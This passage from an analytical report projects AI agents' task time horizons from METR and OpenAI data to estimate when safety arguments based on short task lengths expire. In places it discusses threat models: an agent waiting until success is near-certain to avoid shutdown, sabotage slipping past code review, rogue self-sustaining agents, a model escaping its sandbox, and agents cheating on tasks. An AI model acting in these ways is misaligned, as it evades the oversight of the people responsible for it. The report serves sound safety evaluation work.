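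A tenfold reduction would delay an 80% expiry date by 12 months at the current pace, and a doubling would bring it forward by 3.6 months. Barry's explanation is plausible because many of METR's human times are rough estimates. METR's published values therefore remain a sensible middle estimate. Even so, the disagreement is larger than the gap between the two conversion rules at 80%.

### How far the date moves

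If the 50% horizon is always *r* times the horizon at the required success rate, demanding that rate delays every date by $D \log_2 r$ months, the same delay as making the critical task length *r* times longer. At 3.6 months per doubling, requiring 80% success delays every date by 5.9 months under Ord's rule and 8.4 months with a ratio of five. Ord expected the 99% horizon to reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon, but that assumed seven months per doubling, which is now out of date. At the current pace, the same rule gives 22 months.

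The ratio seems to have been fairly stable. In the retitled version of their paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues give doubling times of 207 days at 50% and 204 days at 80%. Nguyen and Fithian found that using a single slope for all models, which forces the ratio to be constant, predicts unseen results better than using a separate slope for each model on 11 of 12 measures. This is a reason not to read much into the ratio of 10.3 for Claude Opus 4.6, since most of that model's apparent unreliability may be noise.

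The ratio may still have drifted. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon doubled about every 3.4 months and the 80% horizon about every 3.9 months. If that difference continued for 20 months, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon would grow by about two thirds, adding nearly three months to the delay. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) allows for drift by fitting separate trends to the two horizons. But two models, measured on different versions of METR's suite, are weak evidence of drift, and fitting separate trends would project any noise in those measurements years ahead. A constant ratio is the better default until METR has more 80% measurements.

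### Harms that need several successes

The success rate to use depends on what the critical task length covers. If it covers the whole harmful project, a 50% chance of completing a task of that length already accounts for every step having to work, so requiring a high success rate as well would count that difficulty twice. If it covers only the longest of several pieces, the agent has to complete the others too, so it needs a higher success rate on each piece.

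Suppose a harm has ten pieces, each as long as the critical task length, and the agent gets one try at each. For an even chance overall, its success rate on each piece has to be

$$0.5^{1/10} = 93.3\%$$

Under Ord's rule, the 93.3% horizon is exactly a tenth of the 50% horizon, because an agent is as likely to succeed at ten pieces in a row as at one task ten times as long. This delays the date by 12 months. With the logistic curve, the 50% horizon is 21 times the 93.3% horizon, and the delay is 16 months. If most of the pieces are shorter than the longest, the agent will fail at them less often, so the true delay is smaller.

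These figures also assume that success on one piece is independent of success on the next. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which found that the task length at which four runs of the same task all succeed half the time was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If the runs were independent, it would be four times shorter under Ord's rule and almost seven times shorter under the logistic curve. For a harm that involves repeating one kind of chore, such as keeping a server running, the delay may therefore be four or five months rather than the ten months the logistic calculation gives.

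An agent that expected its developer to shut it down after a failure might also hold back until it was nearly certain of success. The relevant success rate would then be one such as 99%, which would delay the date by 22 to 28 months. A safety argument shouldn't rely on this delay, because it depends on the agent being able to judge its own chances and being patient enough to wait.

### Harms that need one success

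For harms that an agent can attempt repeatedly, the relevant success rate is much lower than 50%. With *n* independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each attempt succeeds 6.7% of the time, ten attempts have a 50% chance of at least one success. Under Ord's rule, the 6.7% horizon is 3.9 times the 50% horizon, which makes the date 7 months earlier. Under the logistic curve, it is 21 times as long, which makes the date 16 months earlier.

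The next table shows how this changes the date for a working month of 167 hours, again starting from a 50% horizon of 40 hours in November 2026.

| Success rate needed on each attempt | Constant failure rate | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | April 2029 | October 2029 |
| 93.3% (ten successes in a row) | June 2028 | October 2028 |
| 80% | December 2027 | February 2028 |
| 50% | June 2027 | June 2027 |
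| 6.7% (one success in ten attempts) | November 2026 | February 2026 |

For this last kind of harm, both rules suggest that the argument based on a working month has already failed. The logistic date depends on a part of the curve that nobody has tested well. At ten times the 50% horizon, the logistic curve gives a 12% chance of success, the Weibull curve about 6%, and Ord's rule 0.1%. Ord now thinks the constant rate is too pessimistic about such long tasks, so the true shift is probably more than 7 months, and the Weibull curve gives a shift of 12 months.

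Still lower success rates quickly lead to absurd results. Taken literally, the logistic curve gives today's agents a 1% chance of completing a task that would take a person four working years, while Ord's rule puts the 1% horizon at 266 hours. An evaluator who wants to keep the chance of a catastrophe below 1% can't get a useful date from either curve.

One reply is that repeated attempts at a task aren't independent. In METR's results, GPT-5 always completed about a third of the tasks near its horizon and never completed another third. If it has a 50% chance on each of the remaining tasks, its average success rate is 50%. With ten independent attempts at that rate, the chance of at least one success would be 99.9%. But extra attempts don't help with the tasks it never completes, so the actual figure would be about 67%. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. An agent's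 repeated runs on a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

In the extreme case, an average success rate of 6.7% means that the agent always completes one task in 15 and never completes the others. Ten attempts at the same task then achieve no more than one, and the date doesn't move. If we assume more moderately that ten attempts are equivalent to about three independent ones, each attempt has to succeed 21% of the time, and the date comes 4 months earlier under Ord's rule or 8 months earlier under the logistic curve.

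This reply works best when the agent must attack one particular target. An agent that can choose among many companies has a new task each time, and one of the first ten may have a network it can always break into. Even on a single target, an agent that fails once may succeed on a later attempt. Claude Mythos Preview completed the UK institute's 32-step network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and at that rate ten independent attempts would have a 97% chance of at least one success.

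The other reply is that somebody may notice a failed attempt and stop the next one. Let *q* be the chance that this happens after each failure. An agent that keeps trying until it succeeds or somebody stops it has an even chance overall if its success rate on each attempt is

$$p = \frac{q}{1+q}$$

If defenders catch every failure, the agent gets a single attempt and the 50% date applies. If they catch half of all failures, the agent needs a success rate of one third, and the date comes only 2 to 4 months earlier. If they catch one failure in ten, it needs 9%, so repeated attempts are nearly as useful as in the ten-attempt case.

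Detection rates vary widely between harms. An agent that probes a well-monitored bank may not get a second attempt, but one developing an attack on its own copy of the bank's software can fail any number of times without alerting the bank. A developer who relies on detection also has to show that the monitoring works, which makes the safety case partly a control argument.

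## Adjusting for messy real-world work

The dates so far also assume that the harmful task is as tidy as the ones in METR's suite. Those tasks have a clear goal, come with everything the agent needs, and are scored by a program. Real work is often messier, with unclear goals, missing context, other people involved, or no automatic way to check the result. If agents do much worse at messy tasks, they will take longer to reach the critical task length, and the short-episode argument will hold for longer than projected.

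How much longer depends on whether messiness sets agents back by a constant factor or also slows their progress. Let $g$ be the factor by which the horizon on messy work is currently shorter than the measured horizon $h_0$, and let $D_m$ be the doubling time on messy work. The wait until agents can do a messy task of length $L$ is then

$$m = D_m\left[\log_2\left(\frac{L}{h_0}\right) + \log_2 g\right]$$

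If messy work has the same doubling time as the test tasks, every date moves later by the same number of months. For example, a 12-fold gap with a doubling time of 3.6 months adds 13 months. If progress on messy work is slower, the gap widens over time, so the most distant dates move the most. With doubling times of 3.6 months on test tasks and 7 months on messy work, the gap triples every year.

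### Messiness scores and human review

Kwa and colleagues expected this objection in 2025 and rated their longer tasks on 16 features of messy work, including whether a mistake is irreversible, whether the environment changes while the agent works, and whether the agent has to find out for itself what counts as success. The average task had 3.2 of the 16 features, and none had more than 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

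Agents did worse on the messier tasks than the length of those tasks predicted, and each extra messiness feature lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, as assumed before, a fall from 50% to 42% corresponds roughly to a 31% shorter horizon. Going from 3.2 features to nine would make the horizon about 9 times shorter, and going to 15 would make it about 80 times shorter, which adds 11 to 23 months. Most of that range lies beyond the messiest task in the suite, so this calculation shows only that a large factor is plausible.

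Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in the 2025 paper got above 30% on the messier half of the tasks, and argues that this result deserved as much attention as the time horizon. That is a fair complaint about how people read the headline figure, but the best of those models had a horizon of about an hour, and the expiry date depends more on the trend. Kwa and colleagues found that success rates had risen about as fast on the messier half as on the cleaner half, which is what we would expect if messiness shortened horizons by a constant factor. Even the messier half was fairly tidy, though, so this is weak evidence about work with 12 or 15 of the messiness features.

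METR's suite isn't at the clean extreme either, since very precise specifications can make horizons longer than METR measured, just as vague ones can make them shorter. As examples of precisely specified work, Cotra cites a web browser and the port of a very large game, besides the compiler already mentioned.

The tests are also cleaner than real work because they are scored automatically. According to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, the most important question about a month-long task is whether it has a "test oracle", a reliable way to check the answer. METR asked maintainers of open-source projects to review agents' solutions to problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports in which a project's own tests decide whether a fix works. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed those tests.

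If reviewers rejected half of all working code regardless of its length, an agent that passed every test would still succeed only half the time. No increase in its time horizon would get it to 80%, so a rejection rate like this can't be treated as a delay. In practice, the rate should fall as models get better at meeting reviewers' standards. The agents in METR's study also dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to revise their work after feedback, although human developers usually do.

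### Horizons in other domains

Work can differ from METR's suite in ways other than messiness. METR compared nine benchmarks in 2025 and found that horizons differed more than a hundredfold between domains, with doubling times from 2.5 to 17 months. Agents' horizons were roughly one to a few hours in software, contest mathematics and science questions, but 40 to 100 times shorter when they had to operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking.

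Horizons in computer use were growing about as fast as in software, so the gap between them looked like a constant factor. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 40 to 100 is a delay of 19 to 24 months. Self-driving horizons grew more slowly, doubling every 17 months. At that rate, two doublings take almost three years, compared with about seven months on METR's suite. Few catastrophes depend on driving, but the example shows that AI progress can be several times slower in one domain than in another for years.

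Claude Mythos Preview's results on The Last Ones, the UK institute's 20-hour simulated attack, give a rough horizon for cyberattacks. If the 50% horizon is again five times the 80% horizon, the model's 3 successes in 10 attempts imply a 50% horizon of about 7.5 hours, and the later version's 6 in 10 imply about 32 hours. METR's figure for an early version of the model, 17.4 hours, falls between the two. A single task can't give a precise horizon, but these results give no sign that agents are much worse at cyberattacks than at ordinary software work.

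### Tasks that need judgment

METR's newest tests, described in a November 2026 report by Kinniment and colleagues, include tasks relevant to AI research that call for judgment and that software can't score. Newsroom America, summarizing *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers graded the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

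Models have still improved at designing evaluations. METR's graders rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". These ratings are hard to reconcile with the report that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can meet the bar without being useful. Either way, we can't calculate a doubling time from the grades. They don't measure how long a person would need to design an evaluation that just meets the bar, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

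The same contrast appears in METR's pre-release checks of individual Anthropic models. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. On a more open-ended research task, however, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR also saw it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects that last several weeks.

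By September, METR was using fewer, harder tests. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks. One was a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget, and another was to rate a set of conceptual arguments. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so well in the training contest that METR (2026) judged it substantially better than its predecessor on verifiable tasks. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

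Progress on such work may also be slower. The faster pace since 2024 probably owes a lot to reinforcement learning, which needs a way to score results. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where software can easily check answers. It warns that tasks without such checks may not have sped up as much. If they haven't sped up at all, agents may still be improving on messy work at roughly the old pace of one doubling every seven months.

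### OpenAI's record of delegated work

The best test of whether this is happening is work that people actually give to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated how often coding agents complete tasks that OpenAI's research staff give them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a human two to four hours without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

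OpenAI described an earlier version of its method in September, in the first *Research acceleration* (2026) report. An AI classifier reads the record of each session, estimates how long a person would have taken, and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. This may make the agents look more capable than they are, since tasks with clear outcomes tend to be fairly clean. The November comparison uses an updated method, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

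To test the two possibilities, we have to assume how steeply success falls with task length. With the usual ratio of five, the odds of success fall by a factor of 1.8 each time task length doubles. If agents' horizon on delegated work doubled every 3.6 months, the odds on a task of fixed length should have risen 3.2-fold in the seven months from March to October, compared with only 1.8-fold if the horizon grew at half that speed.

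| Estimated human time | March, actual | October, actual | October, if doubling every 3.6 months | October, if doubling every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 49% | 35% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 32% | 21% |

The actual figures are close to the faster prediction in both rows. With this slope, the horizon on delegated work rose from about 40 minutes in March to about two and a half hours in October. Projecting METR's 40 hours backward at 3.6 months per doubling gives 9.4 hours for mid-March and 36 hours for mid-October. The gap is a factor of about 14 in both months, which is consistent with a constant factor. A constant factor would delay each date by the same amount, almost 14 months.

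If the slope *β* can differ between months, the two March figures imply a slope of 1 and the two October figures imply a shallower slope of about 0.66. The horizon then rises from 51 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months, and the gap widens from a factor of 11 to a factor of 16. Two success rates per month are too few to show which version is right, but both give doubling times quite far from seven months.

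OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so the figures don't isolate changes in ability. Such a shift could affect the figures a lot, because success rates vary widely by task. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs models for users.

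If those two kinds of task were the only ones and the success rate on each stayed the same, increasing monitoring from 10% of delegated tasks to 40% would raise the overall success rate from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. Monitoring was among the uses that grew noticeably between January and August. But OpenAI also found researchers delegating more high-level work and longer tasks. If the tasks within each band also got harder, the figures understate the improvement.

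### Whose hours OpenAI counts

The factor of 14 may also reflect the unit of measurement more than messiness. METR's human times are for skilled newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers in Kwa and colleagues' comparison. If OpenAI's classifier estimates times for one of the company's own researchers, who already knows the code, each of its hours represents more work than one of METR's.

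At that ratio, a task that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours could take a newcomer 15 to 54 hours. An agent that completes such tasks almost half the time would have a time horizon not far below 40 hours. The comparison with the maintainers covered only a handful of issues in one organization's code, so the ratio at OpenAI could be quite different. Still, the measured ratio is large enough to account for most or all of the gap.

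If the critical task length is also measured in newcomers' hours, the evaluator should remove the part of the gap that comes from insiders' speed. Dividing the 14-fold gap by 5 leaves a factor of 2.8, which delays each date by about five months instead of 14 months. Dividing it by 18 leaves no delay. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by timing some newcomers on a sample of the tasks its researchers delegate.

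### Naam's critique

Naam draws a far stronger conclusion from the same data and argues that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do in practice. In Naam's view, benchmarks select for clear-cut tasks because software has to score them. Naam also uses data from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon on how agents perform inside the company.

Naam compares 80% horizons, estimating METR's from the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score. For the models that the companies' staff used, METR's chart implies horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available on September 1, Naam estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

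The larger ratios, 133 and 177, depend on an 80% horizon that METR has never measured. Projecting 40 hours back to September 1 gives a 50% horizon of about 27 hours, almost exactly Naam's figure for 80%. If the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon, the 80% horizon would have been about 5.4 hours. This is 27 times OpenAI's internal figure and 36 times Google's, close to Naam's ratios of 33 and 41 for matched models. At 3.6 months per doubling, those matched-model ratios delay the date by 18 and 19 months, while the larger ratios would delay it by 25 and 27.

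Naam responds to three objections. The first is that the capabilities index may not be the ideal measure. The mismatch between 26.7 and 5.4 hours makes this objection worth taking seriously, at least for the larger ratios. The second is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could help explain why the best models look so much better than the companies' internal results, but it can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's models with themselves.

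The third objection is that some tasks are impossible, which shortens 80% horizons much more than 50% ones. Suppose 15% of the tasks that researchers delegate are impossible for anyone, perhaps because the request rests on a mistake. An agent would then have to complete 94% of the possible tasks to succeed on 80% of all tasks. At the usual slope, this divides its 80% horizon by five, but its 50% horizon by only 1.5. If more than 20% of tasks are impossible, no agent can have an 80% horizon, however capable it is.

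Naam's other main claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts implied. The success rates in the table above are consistent with this if the slope did change. Extrapolating to an 80% success rate gives a horizon of about 13 minutes from the March figures and 16 from the October figures. So the 50% horizon could have grown 2.6-fold over those seven months while the 80% horizon hardly grew. Agents would then be getting better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

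An 80% horizon of 10 or 15 minutes is also hard to measure well, because it lies in the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data. If delegated tasks follow the same pattern, a difference of a few percentage points in the success rate could move the 80% horizon from 5 minutes to 25. Reading a trend into four months of such estimates would be unwise.

Naam also compares the companies' data with the original AI 2027 scenario, a forecast of very fast AI progress, and finds that the scenario's 80% horizons are more than 110 times too long. This is evidence against the scenario's timetable, but an evaluator who starts from METR's measurements doesn't rely on that timetable.

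OpenAI agrees that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original suite, and Newsroom America reports that experts disagree about what the difference means. A lower time horizon on employees' tasks is easy to believe regardless, because ErnestScribbler found that even on METR's own tasks, the horizon's level is much less certain than its growth. The claim that horizons grow more slowly on employees' tasks would need stronger evidence, and at a 50% success rate the evidence so far is mostly against it.

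### How far messiness moves the dates

For the beginning of November 2026, the next table starts from a 2.9-hour horizon on messy work, which is one fourteenth of 40 hours. It does not correct for whose hours OpenAI counts.

| Kind of work | Doubling time | Working month (167 hours) | Working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.6 months | June 2027 | July 2028 |
| Messy | 3.6 months | August 2028 | September 2029 |
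| Messy | 5 months | April 2029 | October 2030 |
| Messy | 7 months | April 2030 | May 2032 |

A constant factor postpones both dates by almost 14 months. At seven months per doubling, agents reach the working month 34 months later than they do on clean work, and the working year 46 months later. A developer relying on the last row should explain why success on OpenAI's delegated tasks rose nearly twice as fast as that row assumes.

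The table assumes a 50% success rate. If a harm needs 80%, multiplying the factor of 14 by the ratio of five between the 50% and 80% horizons gives a factor of 70, or a delay of 22 months. If one of Naam's ratios has already been used to replace a clean horizon with a messy 80% one, applying the ratio of five as well would count the higher success rate twice.

### Whether harmful tasks are messy

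The messiness delay applies only to the extent that the harmful task is messy in the same ways as the work used to make the estimate. Much of the delay doesn't apply to a cyberattack, because many steps visibly work or fail and nobody has to approve the attacker's code. Maintainers may reject a fix because it is badly documented or doesn't match the project's style, but those faults don't stop an attack program from running.

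Live defenders add some messiness, though less for an agent that can practice on its own copy of the software. Given the UK institute's results, a developer would struggle to justify a 14-month delay for attacks on single companies.

Work toward an agent's own goals may also be less ambiguous than delegated work. Some delegated tasks fail because the agent misunderstands what the researcher wants. An agent pursuing its own goal doesn't have to guess anyone's unstated preferences, though it can still choose poor measures of progress, as Mythos 5 did.

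An agent that sustains itself outside anyone's control faces messier work. It has to deal with payment companies, hosting firms and investigators, and it can't start over after a serious mistake. But it can choose cleaner ways to do some of this work, such as renting servers through an automated interface and avoiding suppliers that require a phone call. Suppose one route takes 50 hours of messy work and another takes 200 hours of clean work. With a factor of 14, the messy route is as hard as 700 hours of clean work, so agents will manage the 200-hour route first. An evaluator should therefore convert every plausible route into clean hours before picking the shortest.

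Of the possible harms, OpenAI's figures are most relevant to AI research, because they come from AI research tasks. Choosing what to work on is among the messiest parts of that research, and high-level planning was still a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents produced in August. If the harm is a tenfold speed-up, which leaves people almost no time for review, agents' unaided success rate is the right measure and the delay is probably substantial. But the adjustment should apply only to critical task lengths that don't already allow for messiness, such as a working month, not to METR's lower bound of 20 hours.

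If the harm is a doubling of the pace of progress, agents' unaided success matters less, because people can still help them. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed in the six months before September involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI still says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction. In a survey about a hypothetical trade-off, its median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power to keep the agents. Agents that fail most day-long tasks when left alone can evidently still speed up a research group considerably.

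Human review would help most against sabotage inside an AI company, because the agent's code has to get past staff before it can do damage. If reviewers reject half of the agent's working code for ordinary reasons, they may also reject half of its deliberate faults. This protection depends on the review and has little to do with task length, so it disappears wherever staff accept agents' code without reading it.

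## Checking the method against past forecasts

People have been projecting time horizons since March 2025, so there is now a short record of how well the method works. Most of these forecasts predicted that agents would reach a given horizon later than they did. Errors in this direction are dangerous, because an evaluator who trusted the forecasts would have kept relying on the safety argument after it had failed.

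### METR's six-month projection

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 is the closest real case of a short-episode argument with a date attached. METR put the model's 50% horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, projected OpenAI's progress six months ahead using what it called an "aggressive extrapolation", and concluded that development over that period posed little risk of research automation or rogue replication.

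Nobody could really have tested the version METR had used for GPT-5 three months earlier. It covered "incremental development", which METR defined as any improvement no larger than the step from o3 to GPT-5, so a much better model would not have counted as incremental. METR noticed the circularity and switched to a fixed period.

METR made the projection by resampling its data many times. Each resample gave a growth rate for OpenAI's models and a horizon for the newest one, which METR used to extend the trend. METR dated the starting point 60 days before the newest model's release, in case OpenAI had already been using equally capable models internally. For each future date, its worst case was the value that only 2.5% of the resamples exceeded. For April 2026, this was 13 hours 25 minutes.

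The projection allowed for a large measurement error but did not assume fast growth. The interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max went up to 5 hours 50 minutes. Reaching 13 hours 25 minutes from there takes 1.2 doublings over about seven months if we include the 60 days, or almost six months per doubling. The worst case also includes resamples with unusually fast growth, so the typical growth rate was probably even slower.

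The projection's worst case was below 20 hours, a length METR considered too short to be dangerous, though METR never said what length would be dangerous. METR made exceptions for an algorithmic breakthrough and for an especially large increase in computing power. The projection covered only OpenAI's models, and METR didn't assess misuse or sabotage.

The projection held for OpenAI. By May 2026, METR had measured three newer OpenAI models. The best of them, GPT-5.2, had a horizon of 5.9 hours, less than half the worst case. GPT-5.4 came out about four months after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and had twice its horizon. METR lists GPT-5.5 as unmeasured, so the comparison may leave out OpenAI's best model of that spring.

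METR didn't make its worst-case projection of 13 hours 25 minutes for Anthropic, and a regulator who read it as a ceiling for AI in general would have been wrong within five months. METR's estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, was 17.4 hours, about 30% higher. Nobody can say whether the industry stayed under 20 hours, because METR's tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16.

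The exceptions make the forecast harder to score. Outsiders can't tell whether Mythos Preview resulted from a breakthrough or a very large training run, either of which would fall under METR's exceptions. METR said it hoped to set up systems with developers to catch such breaks in the trend early. Without those systems, a developer can explain away any failed projection as an exception.

The bound also depended on how METR scored the runs. METR counted cheating as failure and kept seven tasks it had identified as problematic. If it had counted cheating as success and dropped those tasks, the model's horizon would have been about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval reaching 17.4 hours, three times the published upper end. Multiplying the worst case by three gives about 40 hours, twice the level METR relied on. METR had good reasons for its choices, since the cheating was unambiguous and it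 had looked for broken tasks only among the failed runs. But its "worst case" didn't allow for those choices being wrong.

### Whether the safety conclusion held

The projection could have been right and the conclusion wrong, or the reverse, because the conclusion also depended on the dangerous level being above 20 hours. Measuring the time horizons of OpenAI's models could not test that assumption.

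As far as public evidence shows, the conclusion was right for the six months it covered. There is no sign that OpenAI's researchers became ten times faster by May 2026, or that one of its models set itself up independently. This is fairly weak support, because a catastrophe would probably not have happened in those months even if its true chance had been 2% rather than close to zero.

It is less clear that the same conclusion would have held six months later. In October 2026, METR found a doubled pace at Anthropic. By Cotra's conversion into research labor, that is already close to METR's definition of research automation, though at a different company. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

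The conclusion also left out the harms that came first. Claude Mythos Preview completed the UK institute's simulated network attack in April, inside METR's six-month window, but cyberattacks count as misuse. The OpenAI model that broke out of its sandbox was doing a task its developer had given it, which is neither research automation nor rogue replication. METR had warned that there might be paths to risk it hadn't covered, but the short version, "low risk until May", omits that warning.

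### Four other forecasts

METR's projection was an upper bound. Other forecasters gave central estimates or drew a specific curve, so their errors are easier to measure. The error can be measured as the number of doublings between the forecast and actual horizons on the same date, or as the number of months between the forecast and actual dates for the same horizon. For 50% horizons, the comparison below uses the Faisal-based estimate of 40 hours at the beginning of November 2026.

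All the horizons compared here are above the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, where doublings were unusually easy.

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues at METR projected that agents would reach a horizon of one working month, 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Those dates are still in the future, but we can check the trend behind them. Starting from 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and doubling every seven months, horizons should have reached 7.3 hours by November 2026. The actual figure is about 40 hours, 2.5 doublings higher, which the seven-month trend would not reach until spring 2028, 17 months later. If agents took until late 2028, the early end of the range, to reach 167 hours, the remaining two doublings would have to take about a year each.

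**Greenblatt, August 2025.** After GPT-5 came out, Greenblatt expected a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years, which put a 50% horizon of two work weeks around the start of 2028. That trend gives 14 hours for November 2026, which is 1.5 doublings too low, and it reaches 40 hours about eight months late. Greenblatt also gave only a 25% chance that agents would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028. At the current pace, agents would reach that level between December 2027 and February 2028, so the chance is now about 50%.

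In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a time horizon of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5, the median implies a doubling time of 5.8 months and a horizon of 19 hours in early November, which is 1.1 doublings too low. Agents had reached Cotra's 80th percentile by then, about six months before the implied trend would have.

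Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in March and guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. This looks like an overcorrection. A horizon of 40 hours in early November, doubling every 3.6 months, would reach 59 hours at the end of December, so the new guess is too high by about 0.8 doublings, or almost three months of growth at that rate.

**AI 2027, April 2025.** The forecast published with this scenario graphed the 80% horizon, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. tdo read the curve as showing 4 hours by the end of 2025. The best model released by then, GPT-5.2, had an 80% horizon of 66 minutes, so the curve was 1.9 doublings too high. Agents probably reached 4 hours between May and July 2026, about five or six months late.

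One of the forecasters replied to tdo that the curve simplified their model, but that it was reasonable to judge them on it. The graph also turned out to contain an error. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario, reports that the 80% horizon had grown at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve. It had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory among those from the underlying model that were fast enough to match the scenario.

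The trajectory that looks successful in the second result seems too high for the 80% horizon, which it puts at about three work weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Getting there from 66 minutes would have taken almost seven doublings in a year, at less than two months each. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth of the 50% horizon, it will be roughly 12 hours at the end of December. In that case, the trajectory is 3.3 doublings too high, and agents will reach 120 hours about a year late. METR hasn't published 80% horizons for these models, but even Naam's much higher estimate for September would give only about 58 hours by December, a full doubling short.

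| Forecast | Date and success rate | Forecast | Actual | Error in doublings | Error in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | November 2026, 50% | 7.3 hours | 40 hours | 2.5 too low | 17 too late |
| Greenblatt | November 2026, 50% | 14 hours | 40 hours | 1.5 too low | 8 too late |
| Cotra (January) | November 2026, 50% | 19 hours | 40 hours | 1.1 too low | 6 too late |
| AI 2027, published curve | End of 2025, 80% | 4 hours | 66 minutes | 1.9 too high | 5–6 too early |
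| AI 2027, corrected | End of 2026, 80% | 120 hours | about 12 hours (projected) | 3.3 too high | about 12 too early |

AI 2027 described one fast scenario, and not all of its forecasters expected it. FutureSearch, which helped write the timeline forecast, was the most conservative and expected superhuman coders in about 2032. Still, a good early score is weak evidence for a curve that speeds up. In early 2026 the corrected trajectory hadn't yet risen far above an ordinary exponential, so the AI 2027 team's comparison couldn't distinguish them.

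### Where the errors came from

The three forecasts that came out too late had good starting points. Projecting the horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 forward at 3.6 months per doubling gives 48, 39 and 42 hours for November 2026. This check relies partly on hindsight, because Kinniment and colleagues estimated the 3.6 months from models of the same period. But it shows that the doubling time can account for nearly all of the error.

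Each forecaster also knew about a faster recent trend and gave it limited weight. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR noted in its original report that progress might have sped up in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months, but it had only six data points to go on. Greenblatt had measured a doubling time of 135 days for 2025 but thought much of the speed-up might be a one-time jump when o3 came out. Cotra started from the long-run trend, which implied a little under 20 hours, and raised the figure to 24 in case the recent trend was real.

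| Starting point | Doubling time used | Forecast for November 2026 | Recent doubling time | Forecast with recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7 months | 7.3 hours | 4 months | 33 hours |
| GPT-5 | 170 days | 14 hours | 135 days | 23 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.8 months | 19 hours | 4 months | 34 hours |

Using the recent pace would have given a better forecast all three times, though it would still have slightly underestimated growth. This supports using the newest doubling time now, but all three forecasts cover the same stretch of fast growth, so they are closer to one test than to three. If growth had slowed in 2026, the forecasters who gave weight to the long-run trend would have done best.

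Forecasts of a further speed-up have also been wrong. Before GPT-5, Greenblatt saw reasonably good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an 8-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was 1.8 doublings short of that. Some people then expected too little progress. One commenter on tdo's posts had predicted that models would fall behind even the slower trend before they reached tasks of 8 to 16 hours, but models reached those tasks without falling behind it.

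Errors in a forecast's starting point matter more when the forecast covers a short period. Cotra's March guess of over 100 hours followed METR's measurement of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Projecting back from 40 hours puts the trend at about 7 hours when that model came out, so the measurement was 0.7 doublings above the trend. Cotra's guess is too high by almost the same amount. The match may be partly luck, because Cotra had warned against taking the 12 hours literally and had other evidence.

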